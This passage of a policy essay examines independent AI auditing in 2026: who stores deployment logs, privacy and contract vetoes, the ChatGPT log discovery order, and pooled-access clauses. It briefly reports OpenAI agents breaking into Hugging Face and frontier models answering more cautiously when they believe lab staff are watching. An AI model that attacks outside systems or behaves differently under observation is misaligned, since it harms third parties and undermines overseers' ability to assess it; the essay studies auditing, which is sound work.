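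By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversation. If an automated system flags it, a reviewer from a small approved group may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the conversation after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires a longer period. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

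These rules limit even an auditor with generous access. The "employee-like access" that Anthropic promised METR's team would not by itself let them read the insurer's conversation, because ordinary employees can't read it either. Anthropic would have to make the auditor an approved reviewer, and reviewers look for misuse by customers, not for faults in the model. The log of reviewers' access would be easier to share. An auditor could use it to check whether Anthropic follows its own rule without seeing what the insurer wrote.

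### The same request through a cloud company

Now suppose the insurer buys the same model through Amazon Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock rejects the insurer's requests until an administrator switches the account to a setting that permits review by AWS. AWS then runs the model on its own systems and keeps each request and answer for up to 30 days. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Anthropic requires human review as a condition of offering the model, but AWS reviews the content and Anthropic doesn't receive it. AWS's human reviewers check only traffic that an automated classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

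An auditor with complete access to Anthropic would therefore find no record of the insurer's conversation. The auditor would have to ask AWS for it, and AWS has no agreement with the auditor and didn't request the audit.

This arrangement is recent. When Fable 5 came out in June, AWS told Bedrock customers that they had to let it share their conversations with Anthropic. AWS has since removed the sentence about that transfer from its terms, on September 2 according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), and now says the old sharing setting has no effect. Different companies could therefore hold the evidence of an incident in July and of an identical one in October. AWS customers can also buy the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored records as it does for direct customers.

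Anthropic itself runs the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry, and Microsoft describes Anthropic as the data processor, meaning the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure, where Anthropic also stores flagged content it wants to review. Fable and Mythos run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. An auditor interested in the insurer's request would go to Anthropic. Microsoft is the data processor for other models that Azure hosts and manages, so an auditor would have to go to Microsoft for those.

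Google Cloud has a separate contract for the most capable models, the *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. By accepting the addendum, the insurer instructs Google to store its requests and the model's answers for up to 30 days. Google may examine them with automated tools or, where necessary, authorised staff, but only to make sure customers use the model safely and within the rules. Companies that resell the service must impose equivalent terms on their own customers.

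It is unclear whether Anthropic also gets a copy. Google Cloud tells customers that Anthropic requires them to turn on data sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its logging guide describes passing the conversations to Anthropic in real time. But according to Anthropic's help page, the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Google's sharing requirement mentions only the first versions of Fable and Mythos, so the companies may treat later versions differently. Alternatively, one of the pages may be out of date.

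For a request to Fable, the four routes compare as follows:

| Route | Who stores the conversation | Who may read it | Can Anthropic see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic, 30 days or longer if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Yes, under its review rules |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS staff, if flagged | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, 30 days or longer if flagged | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Yes, under its review rules |
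| Google Cloud | Google, up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, and Anthropic where sharing is on | The companies' accounts differ |

OpenAI similarly lacks some deployment logs for its own models. AWS keeps only flagged traffic from OpenAI's closed models and doesn't pass it on. Google logs all traffic to the GPT Astra models, but its logging guide lists Anthropic as the only developer that can receive copies.

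The insurer may have a copy too. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* advises customers to keep at least their last 30 days of logs, and Google offers a tool that saves all of them, or a random share, to the customer's database. If the insurer has a copy, an auditor could get the conversation from it, and neither Google nor Anthropic could block that access. The copy wouldn't include either company's safety flags, though.

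One party's records are sometimes not enough to identify the model behind an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had evidence from its own servers but didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* recounts that Hugging Face learned this five days later, when OpenAI disclosed it.

### Weights on a host's computers

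A cloud host has less power over weights than over logs, because the developer normally has another copy of the weights. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon's Bedrock team owns and operates a separate account for each developer in each region, copies the developer's model software into it, and gives the developer no access. Anthropic therefore couldn't let an auditor into one of those accounts, but it can give the auditor access to its own copy of the weights, which is enough for most questions.

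It isn't enough if the auditor wants to know whether Bedrock's customers get the same model that the auditor examined. The auditor could send identical prompts to both copies and compare the answers, which would reveal any large differences. For stronger evidence, AWS could compute a digital fingerprint of its copy of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the auditor could compare it with the fingerprint of Anthropic's copy. The fingerprints would reveal nothing about the weights. But they would also differ if AWS had merely converted the file to run on its own chips, and the auditor would then need AWS to explain the conversion.

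Developers also rent cloud computers for training and for their own services. The developer controls the account and can usually create a login for an auditor. The host could suspend the account to stop an audit, but that would shut down a valuable customer's business to prevent something that would do the host little harm. METR, Apollo and Transluce arranged their 2026 visits with the developers. So although a host that holds the weights could in theory block an audit, this is a weak explanation for why audits haven't happened.

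### What contracts and privacy law forbid

Business customers usually protect their conversations with a confidentiality clause. Like a clause on recipients in a data licence, it may allow access for a contractor whom the developer pays but not for an unpaid, independent auditor. Google's addendum is stricter because it specifies who may have access and limits them to a single purpose. A study of whether Claude flatters its users would probably fall outside that purpose.

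The customer can waive such a clause, and a developer can write an exception for auditors into its next contract. Either is a bigger step than letting the developer remove customer data from an audit report, because the auditor would read the data before anyone removed it.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives business customers a way to block the sharing of their own logs. It separates the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, who acts on the controller's instructions. When a business uses a model, the business is normally the controller and the developer or cloud host is the processor. A processor that gave logs to an auditor for the auditor's own research would exceed its instructions. It could instead appoint the auditor as a subcontractor, but the customer must authorise subcontractors, either one by one or through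 a general permission that lets it object to each.

People who chat with a consumer service have no equivalent power. The developer is the controller of their data and, as with personal details in training data, may not need consent to share it. It must tell users what it does with the data, and they can object. It needs a further justification to share sensitive details, such as those about health, religion or sexuality, which people often discuss with chatbots. The regulation doesn't cover truly anonymous data, but deleting names may not make a conversation anonymous if what it describes still identifies the person.

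The Stored Communications Act of 1986, the main American statute on stored messages, prohibits companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of users' messages. Exceptions include consent from the sender or recipient and disclosures necessary to provide the service or to protect the company's rights or property. The Act has no general exception for research or safety audits, but it lets a company give a private auditor records that don't reveal contents, such as the times and number of requests.

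Congress wrote the Act with email and outsourced data processing in mind, and whether it covers chatbot conversations is unsettled. A ChatGPT user is writing to OpenAI's own system. If that makes OpenAI the recipient, its consent would be enough to allow disclosure. AWS would have a better argument for refusing under the Act because it stores records for other businesses, but the customer could then consent itself.

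Several of these claims can apply to one conversation. A hospital might use an appointment app from a software firm that runs Claude through Bedrock. The patient has privacy rights, the hospital and the software firm have contracts, and AWS has the stored record. Anthropic, which an auditor would normally approach first, has no record to hand over. Large companies told Anthropic that even one more "trusted data vendor" would oblige them to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Letting an auditor read their logs could require the same notices and contract changes.

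### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The lawsuit in which newspapers searched OpenAI's training data also tested whether privacy could keep outsiders away from the company's logs. In May 2024, the newspapers asked for conversations related to their articles. OpenAI stores old conversations in compressed form and can't search their text until it unpacks them, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The newspapers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI then spent months unpacking them and removing identifying details.

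OpenAI and the newspapers disagreed about who would search the sample of 20 million logs. OpenAI wanted to run keyword searches and hand over the matches, while the newspapers wanted the whole sample. Magistrate Judge Wang sided with the newspapers in her *Order* of November 7, 2025. She found that OpenAI had not explained why removing identifying details, together with the existing protective order, would not protect its users.

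OpenAI (2025) objected that the newspapers had requested only conversations related to their articles. The newspapers themselves estimated that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. The rest belonged to people outside the lawsuit, who might have asked for help with an immigration problem or a letter to a partner. OpenAI also cited research on how easily people can be identified from supposedly anonymous data, and pointed out that the Times had claimed reporters' privilege over some of its own logs.

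District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) lists the three safeguards he relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the protective order, which restricts how the newspapers can use the material. OpenAI had compared the case with one about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein answered that ChatGPT's users had voluntarily disclosed their messages to the company. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he also upheld Wang's rejection of the keyword searches. Machine Herald (2026), a news site that publishes AI-written articles, reported in April that later orders had brought the total above 100 million conversations.

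The order covered only the consumer version of ChatGPT, not ChatGPT Enterprise or products that companies built on OpenAI's models. The people with the least bargaining power therefore had their conversations disclosed.

The argument over keywords matters for audits too, because an auditor looking for manipulation or deception can't list the words a manipulative model would use, as a newspaper can when searching for its own sentences. The auditor has to review conversations that look irrelevant, by hand or with software, and needs a great many of them if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 600 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 8%. A sample of 5 million, the number Anthropic agreed to produce in a separate lawsuit brought by music publishers, would contain about 150 cases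 and give a margin of 16%, while a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

Nobody asked the users for permission to include those 20 million conversations, and no user could have kept one out of the sample by refusing. OpenAI objected on their behalf, citing privacy, and once the court rejected that objection, no one else's consent was needed. An invited auditor has no court order, but OpenAI could give the auditor a similar sample under similar safeguards, at least where privacy law and its promises to users allow it.

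Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued instead in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data in the first place.

### Records that nobody kept

Many business customers already have zero data retention, the arrangement that Kriger's argument favours. It is also normal for many models on Bedrock. For example, AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, even if the customer has agreed to retention for other models.

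Not storing logs blocks an auditor more completely than confidentiality does. A customer can waive a confidentiality clause and a judge can override it, but neither can recover a conversation that no one stored. A court can only order a company to start keeping records. In May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention.

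The promise has exceptions. Anthropic says that files a customer uploads through its file service stay there until the customer deletes them, and that an answer-formatting feature stores some data for up to 24 hours. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report such material. When Claude runs on Azure, Anthropic separately stores safety scores, identifiers and billing data, which contain none of the conversation's text. An auditor could use such data to count suspicious requests, but not to find out whether the suspicion was justified.

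Missing logs distort an audit more when they all come from one kind of use than when they are missing at random. Suppose a model misleads people in 1 of every 10,000 consumer conversations and in 10 of every 10,000 business tasks. Business tasks make up 40% of its use, and nobody keeps their logs. An auditor who read every surviving log would report a rate of 1 in 10,000, when the true rate was 4.6. More consumer logs would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. If the missing 40% were a random selection instead, the estimate would stay close to the true rate.

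Customers who want this privacy can switch providers if they don't get it. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who said that a big Dutch bank had banned Claude on Microsoft Foundry because of where its data would be processed and by whom. Anthropic's 30-day rule caused wider problems, especially for regulated companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by designing systems that check conversations for misuse without letting their own staff read them.

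### Records that only the customer can open

Anthropic announced its system in September 2026 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, after working on the design with more than 100 companies, including large American banks. A customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen passwords. The alerts go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's staff then have to work through the alerts.

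Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable, and on Bedrock this concession runs until December 31, 2026. For now, the programme has therefore reduced the number of stored conversations. Once the system is running, those customers' conversations will be stored, which is better for an auditor, but each customer will decide who can read its own.

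Evidence about how well the software works will also be scattered. If a bank's security team investigates ten warnings and finds that nine were false alarms, that result belongs to the bank. An auditor would need findings from many such teams to work out how often Anthropic's detector is right.

OpenAI's version is more centralised. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, August 2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Customers can keep the content on their own infrastructure. An option still under development would let them keep it on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys that only they have. When the software detects a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Customers can choose to show OpenAI the conversation to appeal against a suspension or help with an investigation.

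An auditor at OpenAI could therefore count alerts of each kind across all customers and check whether the company acted on the serious ones, but would need the customer's help to judge whether an alert was correct. OpenAI planned to publish a technical paper in September. Until then, outsiders couldn't check that the system could trace patterns across conversations without anyone at OpenAI reading them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

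An auditor could test both detectors without real conversations. With the developer's permission, the auditor could open several accounts, split a harmful project among them, and see whether the software flagged it. This would measure how well a detector catches attacks the auditor has thought of, but not how often real customers attempt them or what the model does in ordinary work.

Answering those questions requires the customers' own records, and this is where deployment logs come closest to an anticommons. To study typical use, an auditor could work with whichever companies agreed, though they might differ from those that refused. To reconstruct an attack that ran through stolen accounts at five companies, the auditor would need records from all five. If each company independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the auditor would get all the records only 59% of the time. Anthropic could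 avoid seeking each permission separately by making access for an approved auditor a condition of using Fable, as it did with 30-day retention, but it would risk losing customers who refused.

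## Are AI systems under-audited because of many vetoes or because of one?

Most of the gaps in AI auditing so far exist because developers refused access. Vetoes held by data licensors, cloud hosts and customers affect fewer audits, mainly those that need business customers' conversations. Few auditors have got far enough to face these vetoes.

### How much auditing happened in 2026

Brundage and colleagues found in January that most outside auditors had the same access as ordinary users. A few could test a model before release, but seldom more than a few weeks ahead, and they often had only days to do it. Auditors rarely if ever received training data, chains of thought, a model's internal activity or even basic documents about its training. The deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of consisted of tests through an interface, some internal documents, chains of thought, versions of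 a model without the usual refusals, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

OpenAI and Anthropic worked with outside evaluators regularly, while Meta, Mistral and xAI did so less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

By December, auditors had gained much more access at two companies. METR had interviewed Anthropic's staff and read its private risk report, and OpenAI had agreed to let different assessors examine chains of thought, selected training data and models' internal activity.

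These visits mostly cover material that the developer can share without anyone else's permission. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, said its first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". No bank or hospital has a contractual claim over records of OpenAI's own staff using a model. No invited auditor has reported searching a developer's whole training set or reading business customers' conversations. With a judge's backing, the newspapers suing OpenAI have searched its training data and obtained millions of consumer conversations.

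### When is a system under-audited?

Under-auditing is a kind of underuse, so a system with few audits is under-audited only if the benefits of another audit would outweigh the lost privacy, leaked secrets and auditor's time.

Suppose an audit costs $1 million. The model has a 2% chance of containing a fault that would do $200 million of harm, and the audit has a 50% chance of finding that fault in time to fix it. On average the audit prevents $2 million of harm, so it is worth doing. But suppose the developer pays the whole cost and would bear only a quarter of the harm. A developer that considered only its own finances would refuse to spend $1 million to save itself an average of $500,000, and the model would be under-audited even though nobody else had a veto.

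Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for a real model, so the evidence is indirect. Brundage and colleagues note that developers rely on training and deployment documents to judge whether their safeguards work, which suggests that outsiders would learn something from them too. Outside tests of an AI model rarely last more than a few weeks, and the Hugging Face investigation lasted six days, whereas certifying an aircraft takes months. When METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report, it reached a less reassuring conclusion about the early-warning threshold than the company had.

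Leading systems therefore probably get too few audits, at least of the lighter kind. The case for the deepest audits is weaker, because they cost far more and auditors don't yet know how to do some of them.

### One audit with three questions

In a hypothetical case, a developer has trained a model on scraped web pages and a newspaper publisher's archive. The licence lets only the developer's employees and contractors use the archive. A bank uses the model through a cloud host, which stores the bank's requests and the model's answers for 30 days. A nonprofit auditor that takes no money from the developer has three questions.

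The auditor wants to know whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The test requires a version of the model without the usual refusals, and a way to fine-tune it. The developer can supply both from its own computers. The publisher has no say, since running the model doesn't give anyone the archive, and the bank and the cloud host aren't involved. The auditor therefore needs only the developer's consent, unless some of its staff are foreign nationals, in which case export controls might also require a government's consent.

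The auditor also wants to know whether the model repeats the newspaper's articles word for word. It can give the model the opening of a published article and see whether it continues with the rest. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers can extract some training data through an ordinary interface, so an account with the developer may be enough. The auditor might also need the publisher's consent to find out where the model learned an article. The same text might have come from the licensed archive or from a copy on a scraped page, and the auditor would have to search the archive to tell which. It would then need consent from both the developer and the publisher, although the publisher would probably want to know the answer too.

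Finally, the auditor wants to know whether criminals are using the model for fraud. If they use only the bank's account and the bank has kept its own copy of the conversations, the bank's consent is enough. But if they use stolen accounts at the bank and four other companies, the auditor needs all five customers to consent, the cloud host to hand over any conversations the customers didn't keep, and the developer to say which ones its safeguards flagged. If each of the seven independently agreed 90% of the time, all of them would agree only 48% of the time.

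The five tests for an anticommons give different results for each question:

| Test | Help with a weapon | Repeated articles | Fraud across five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent holders? | No, one | One, or two to trace the source | Seven |
| Can each exclude in practice? | The developer can | The developer can; the publisher might, through its licence | Yes, by contract or custody |
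| Does the auditor need every permission? | Yes | Not the publisher's, for published articles | Yes, except the host's where customers kept copies |
| Is there no cheap way to assemble them? | Nothing to assemble | The developer could run the search and report only counts | A standard contract clause might work, but some customers would resist |
| Would a sole owner agree? | Often not, before 2026 | Doubtful, given the risk of lawsuits | Doubtful |

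Only the fraud investigation looks much like an anticommons, and even there it isn't clear that a sole owner would grant access. Consumer chat logs offer a rough comparison, because individual users have little power to stop disclosure and the developer is close to being a sole owner. Developers have still shared little. OpenAI fought the order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic gave the researchers in its usage pilot only aggregate figures. However, OpenAI was dealing with an opponent in court and might treat an auditor it had chosen more generously.

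Experts also disagree about how much real conversations would add to an audit. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think it is being watched. Transluce found some support for this in August, when frontier models gave slightly more cautious answers if they believed they were talking to employees of an AI lab. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of conversations don't help anyone anticipate new problems. If he is right, an auditor could do much useful work without collecting those seven consents.

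### What else could explain the gap

The speed of the changes in 2026 is the best evidence that the developer is the main obstacle. OpenAI reached its agreements in November, little more than two months after the chief executives' promises in September, and Anthropic moved even faster. If dozens of outside permissions had been holding these visits back, a change of mind by two companies should have had much less effect. Anthropic's stated reason for redacting parts of METR's report, to avoid helping other developers, was also its own rather than a third party's.

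People who work in the field also direct their demands at developers. In September more than 100 of them signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want AI companies to admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, give them full editorial control, and let them describe the terms of their access. But auditors may underestimate other vetoes because they usually deal only with the developer. If the developer's lawyers exclude an archive from an audit because of a licence clause, the auditor may never hear about the clause.

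In the fraud investigation, the developer's veto and the others could both matter. Suppose the seven holders decide independently, with the developer agreeing 30% of the time and each of the other six agreeing 90% of the time. The auditor would then get all seven permissions 16% of the time. That would rise to 30% if the other six gave up their vetoes, and to 53% if the developer always agreed instead. Winning over the developer therefore helps more than removing the other six vetoes, unless the developer already agrees more than 53% of the time. The other vetoes will matter more as developers become more willing to agree.

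Weak incentives are one reason a developer refuses an audit, as in the example of the $1 million audit. Brundage and colleagues add that when only some companies submit to audits, careful developers bear costs that their rivals avoid. An audit can pay for itself by reassuring large customers or insurers, but only if they can tell a serious audit from a superficial one. Krywko reports that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit, so a developer that pays for one may get little credit for it.

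The risk of theft explains how developers give access better than it explains whether they give it. It accounts for having auditors work on site or on company-supplied devices. But companies in many industries routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers hired to break into their systems. Some leading AI developers already use conventional security auditors. A developer that worried only about theft could give auditors wide access inside a secure room.

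There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo at 15 to 20. A team of six, like the one Apollo is sending to OpenAI, would have been about a third of Apollo's staff. They suggest that shortages of time and resources may be the greatest barrier to rigorous work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and access to employees, because a million documents are useless to auditors who can't ask about them.

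More auditors would help most with deep audits of many companies at once. Brundage and colleagues thought the field could probably provide the lighter levels of audit widely, but couldn't immediately meet demand if every frontier developer wanted the highest level. A shortage of auditors doesn't explain why Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models, since Transluce's staff will already have done the work. But a shortage could make vetoes held by many parties harder to overcome, because a team of 15 has nobody to spend months writing to publishers and banks.

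### Permission to train and permission to audit

The strongest objection to the anticommons diagnosis is that developers have already negotiated with publishers, cloud hosts and thousands of business customers to train and sell their models. A company that can get permission to build a commercial product from an archive could presumably get permission for a few auditors to search it.

One reply is that many contracts predate the idea of an embedded evaluator. A licence from 2023 may not mention auditors, and the developer can't add a clause without the publisher's agreement. This problem should shrink as licences come up for renewal. A developer with 20 three-year licences would renew about seven a year, and could ask for an audit clause each time. Customer terms can change faster. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its most capable models on a single day in June, though the change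 drew objections.

The companies that sign the contracts also can't waive every legal restriction on access. A bank can agree to show an auditor its own business records, but it can't waive its customers' privacy rights, and no contract can override an export control. An auditor who is counting news articles can usually address privacy by masking personal details, but masking is less useful in a fraud investigation, where the names and account numbers may be the evidence.

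The other reply is that the publisher was paid for its archive and the bank got a useful model, but an audit offers them little except a small risk. Suppose the publisher sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak that would cost it $5 million. Its expected loss is $5,000, which is reason enough to ignore a letter from a nonprofit. But a developer that pays the publisher $10 million a year could cover that loss by paying 0.05% more. The publisher's indifference therefore explains why an auditor would fail to get consent, but not why the developer couldn't buy it.

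The objection holds up well for training data. Developers can offer money and repeat business, so they could get most of the permissions at little cost if they wanted the audit. An outside auditor can't offer either, and the contracts that require those permissions could block the auditor completely. Business customers' conversations are a harder case, because a large bank can threaten to leave the developer, and the bank's own customers keep their rights whatever the bank signs.

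### When more queries can replace deeper access

A party that holds weights, training data or deployment logs can veto an audit only if the auditor can't do it without them. In experiments with artificial auditors, Goyal and colleagues measured the extent to which more queries or a larger auditor can replace access to a model's internals.

For the fairness task, the measure was the average error in the auditor's estimates. For swapped answers and lies, it was how often the auditor would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1.

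| Task | More queries | Larger auditor | Deeper view of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating unfairness (reduction in average error) | 0.04 to 0.10, for larger auditors | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Catching swapped answers (gain in score) | Little beyond about 100 queries | Little, except for the smallest auditors | About 0.19 in total |
| Detecting lies (gain in score) | 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035, with 3,000 transcripts | 0.13 from one internal layer, 0.01 or less from each further layer |

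Fairness depends on a model's outputs, so an auditor can mostly assess it by asking the model more questions. But an auditor that sees only the final answers can't detect swapped answers, because they look as plausible as real ones. Its score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had.

Lie detection falls in between. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with all 3,000 transcripts and the layer. Thirty times as much data therefore almost made up for a refusal to show the internals. How well data could substitute for internals depended on the model, though. With the reply text alone, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral's model to 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and Mistral's was the only one of the four models for which extra data could fully replace the missing layers.

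The lie detectors also did badly on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which a model changes the answer it would normally give, the auditors of two models did no better than guessing. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. If a developer and an auditor agreed to swap access for queries based on results for familiar lies, both could therefore be badly mistaken about what the audit would catch.

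These results weaken the developer's veto in some audits. If a fairness auditor can do the job by sending the model more queries, it may need only an ordinary account, enough money to pay for the queries, and a query limit high enough to allow them. But if the auditor needs a special version of the model or an unusual number of queries, the developer controls that access as well as access to the internals. The auditor can then bargain over which kind of access it gets, but only with the developer.

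We can learn less from the experiments about the other holders, because Goyal and colleagues didn't vary access to training data or deployment logs, though they suggest both as extensions. A replacement does most to break up an anticommons when someone other than the original holder can supply it. The published newspaper can replace the licensed archive in a test for repeated articles, and a bank's own records can replace the cloud host's. A crime spread over five companies has no comparable substitute, since records from four of them would leave out part of what happened.

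### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Transluce's pilot at OpenAI may help show whether one party or many are blocking audits. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI declined requests because of contracts with publishers or customers, that would support the anticommons diagnosis, particularly if Transluce could read the clauses. Refusals to protect OpenAI's own secrets would suggest instead that the developer is the one blocking access.

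Training data allows a cleaner comparison. Developers train partly on text that their own models wrote, most of which no publisher licenses. If auditors could search that text but not licensed archives, the licences would probably be the reason. If they could search neither, removing the publishers' vetoes would change little. Deployment logs allow the same comparison between records of a developer's own staff and records of its business customers.

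Byrne has asked Anthropic for a confidential copy of the METR report. If Anthropic agrees, its objection was mainly to publication, but if it refuses, it will need a reason other than the fear that rivals would read a published copy.

A lack of money and a lack of incentives should have different effects. If a shortage of auditors were limiting audits, developers would be offering access that nobody had the staff to take up, and new funding would quickly lead to more audits. If weak incentives were the problem, developers should widen access once insurers or large customers refused to deal with unaudited companies, even if every licence and customer contract stayed the same.

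The clearest sign of an anticommons would be a developer that wanted an audit but had to give up because a publisher, a cloud host or a customer refused permission. No developer has publicly described such a case. A developer would have little reason to hide one, since it would shift the blame to someone else.

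## Which shared access arrangements could replace separate permissions?

Pooled access replaces many separate permissions with one set of terms, or with one body that can grant access on everyone's behalf. It is most useful when publishers, cloud hosts and business customers can each block access. It can't force an unwilling developer to admit an auditor, though some arrangements make admitting one less burdensome or make a refusal easier to see.

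### How pools work elsewhere

A patent pool lets a manufacturer license many owners' patents in one contract. In 1997, electronics companies and Columbia University formed one for MPEG-2, the video format later used on DVDs. An independent expert checked that the format needed each patent. The pool's administrator, MPEG LA, granted the licences. Manufacturers paid a fee for each device, and the owners divided the money according to how many patents each had contributed.

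Lucent helped plan the pool but kept its own patents out and sought separate royalties. The car park example shows why an owner might do this. The four permit sellers earn 400 each when they set prices separately and 625 each when they set a joint price. If only three join the pool, the pool and the holdout each charge about 33. The holdout earns 1,111, while the three members split the same amount and get 370 each, less than they earned before the pool existed. Drivers still pay less in total, 67 instead of 80. A pool is easier to hold together when its members also make the product and want cheap licences themselves, as Sony and Philips did.

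Music licensing works in a similar way. Songwriters and publishers join a collecting society, such as ASCAP in the United States, which sells radio stations and restaurants a blanket licence for all its members' songs. The society divides the fees among members, roughly by how often licensees play their songs. Members can't refuse the blanket licence to a particular radio station, but holdouts can join a rival society or license their own songs. In 2013 the manager Irving Azoff founded Global Music Rights, which signed a few very popular songwriters, and stations that wanted to play their songs then needed another licence.

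European banks pool their rights to inspect cloud providers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have audit rights in their contracts with cloud providers they rely on for critical functions. The rules let banks use those rights jointly with other customers of the same provider. Banks and insurers in the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group send a joint team to a provider such as AWS or Google Cloud and pay for the auditors. The provider grants access once for the whole group instead of separately for each customer. A bank that stays out keeps its own right to inspect. A provider that refused an inspection would break its contracts and risk losing regulated customers, but it can propose another form of assurance if the inspection would endanger other customers' data.

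The banks' arrangement is the closest to an AI audit because its organisers want the results. Patent owners and songwriters join pools to get paid, but a publisher earns no royalty from an audit.

### Consent written in advance

A developer can ask for permission when it signs a data licence, a cloud contract or a customer agreement, years before any auditor arrives. The AI Evaluator Forum did not go this far in its open letter. It asked for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, but with exceptions for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties. Those parties would therefore keep their vetoes. A clause with the following content would remove most of them, where "the Supplier" is the licensor, cloud host or customer:

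1. The Developer may let an Approved Auditor examine the Supplier's material to assess the safety, security or lawful operation of the Developer's models.
2. An Approved Auditor has no stake in a competitor of the Supplier and has signed the attached confidentiality terms. It need not work for the Developer or accept payment from it.
3. The auditor searches the material on the Developer's or the cloud host's systems. It may take away counts, statistics and short masked extracts, but no other copies.
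4. The Developer gives ten working days' notice. The Supplier may object only if the auditor does not meet these terms or the law forbids the disclosure. An objection covers only the material it concerns.
5. Whoever stores customers' conversations keeps a random 1% of them for 90 days.
6. The Developer compensates the Supplier, up to an agreed limit, for any loss that a leak by the auditor causes.
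7. The Supplier puts the same terms into its contracts with resellers and subcontractors.
8. The auditor may report what share of the material it could not examine, and why.

The clause includes a sentence about payment because some licences admit only employees and contractors, which might exclude an unpaid auditor. The compensation term is meant for publishers that would otherwise see only a small risk in an audit. In Europe, the clause could also count as a business customer's instruction to share its logs, though the customer would need a lawful reason to give that instruction.

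When an audit begins, the developer checks that the auditor meets the terms, sends the notices, and gives the auditor access to any material nobody has validly objected to sharing. Silence counts as consent, so an indifferent publisher is unlikely to block access.

Large customers can strike the clause out. The resulting gaps do limited damage to a study of typical use, as long as the auditor reports them, but they do much more when an auditor has to reconstruct an attack that ran through five companies. If 80% of customers have signed and the attackers picked their victims at random, there is only a 33% chance that all five have signed. That chance rises to 77% if 95% of customers have signed, and to 95% if 99% have. Reconstructing such an attack would therefore require nearly every customer to accept the clause, and the auditor would need the full logs instead of a 1% sample. The clause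 also only permits the developer to admit an auditor, so a publisher that wanted an audit would have to negotiate a clause that requires one.

### Common terms for auditors

Auditors can also standardise their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. An evaluator compares its agreement with the developer against these conditions, fills in a checklist on matters such as the developer's control over the evaluator and staff conflicts of interest, and publishes the answers with its report. METR has done this, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

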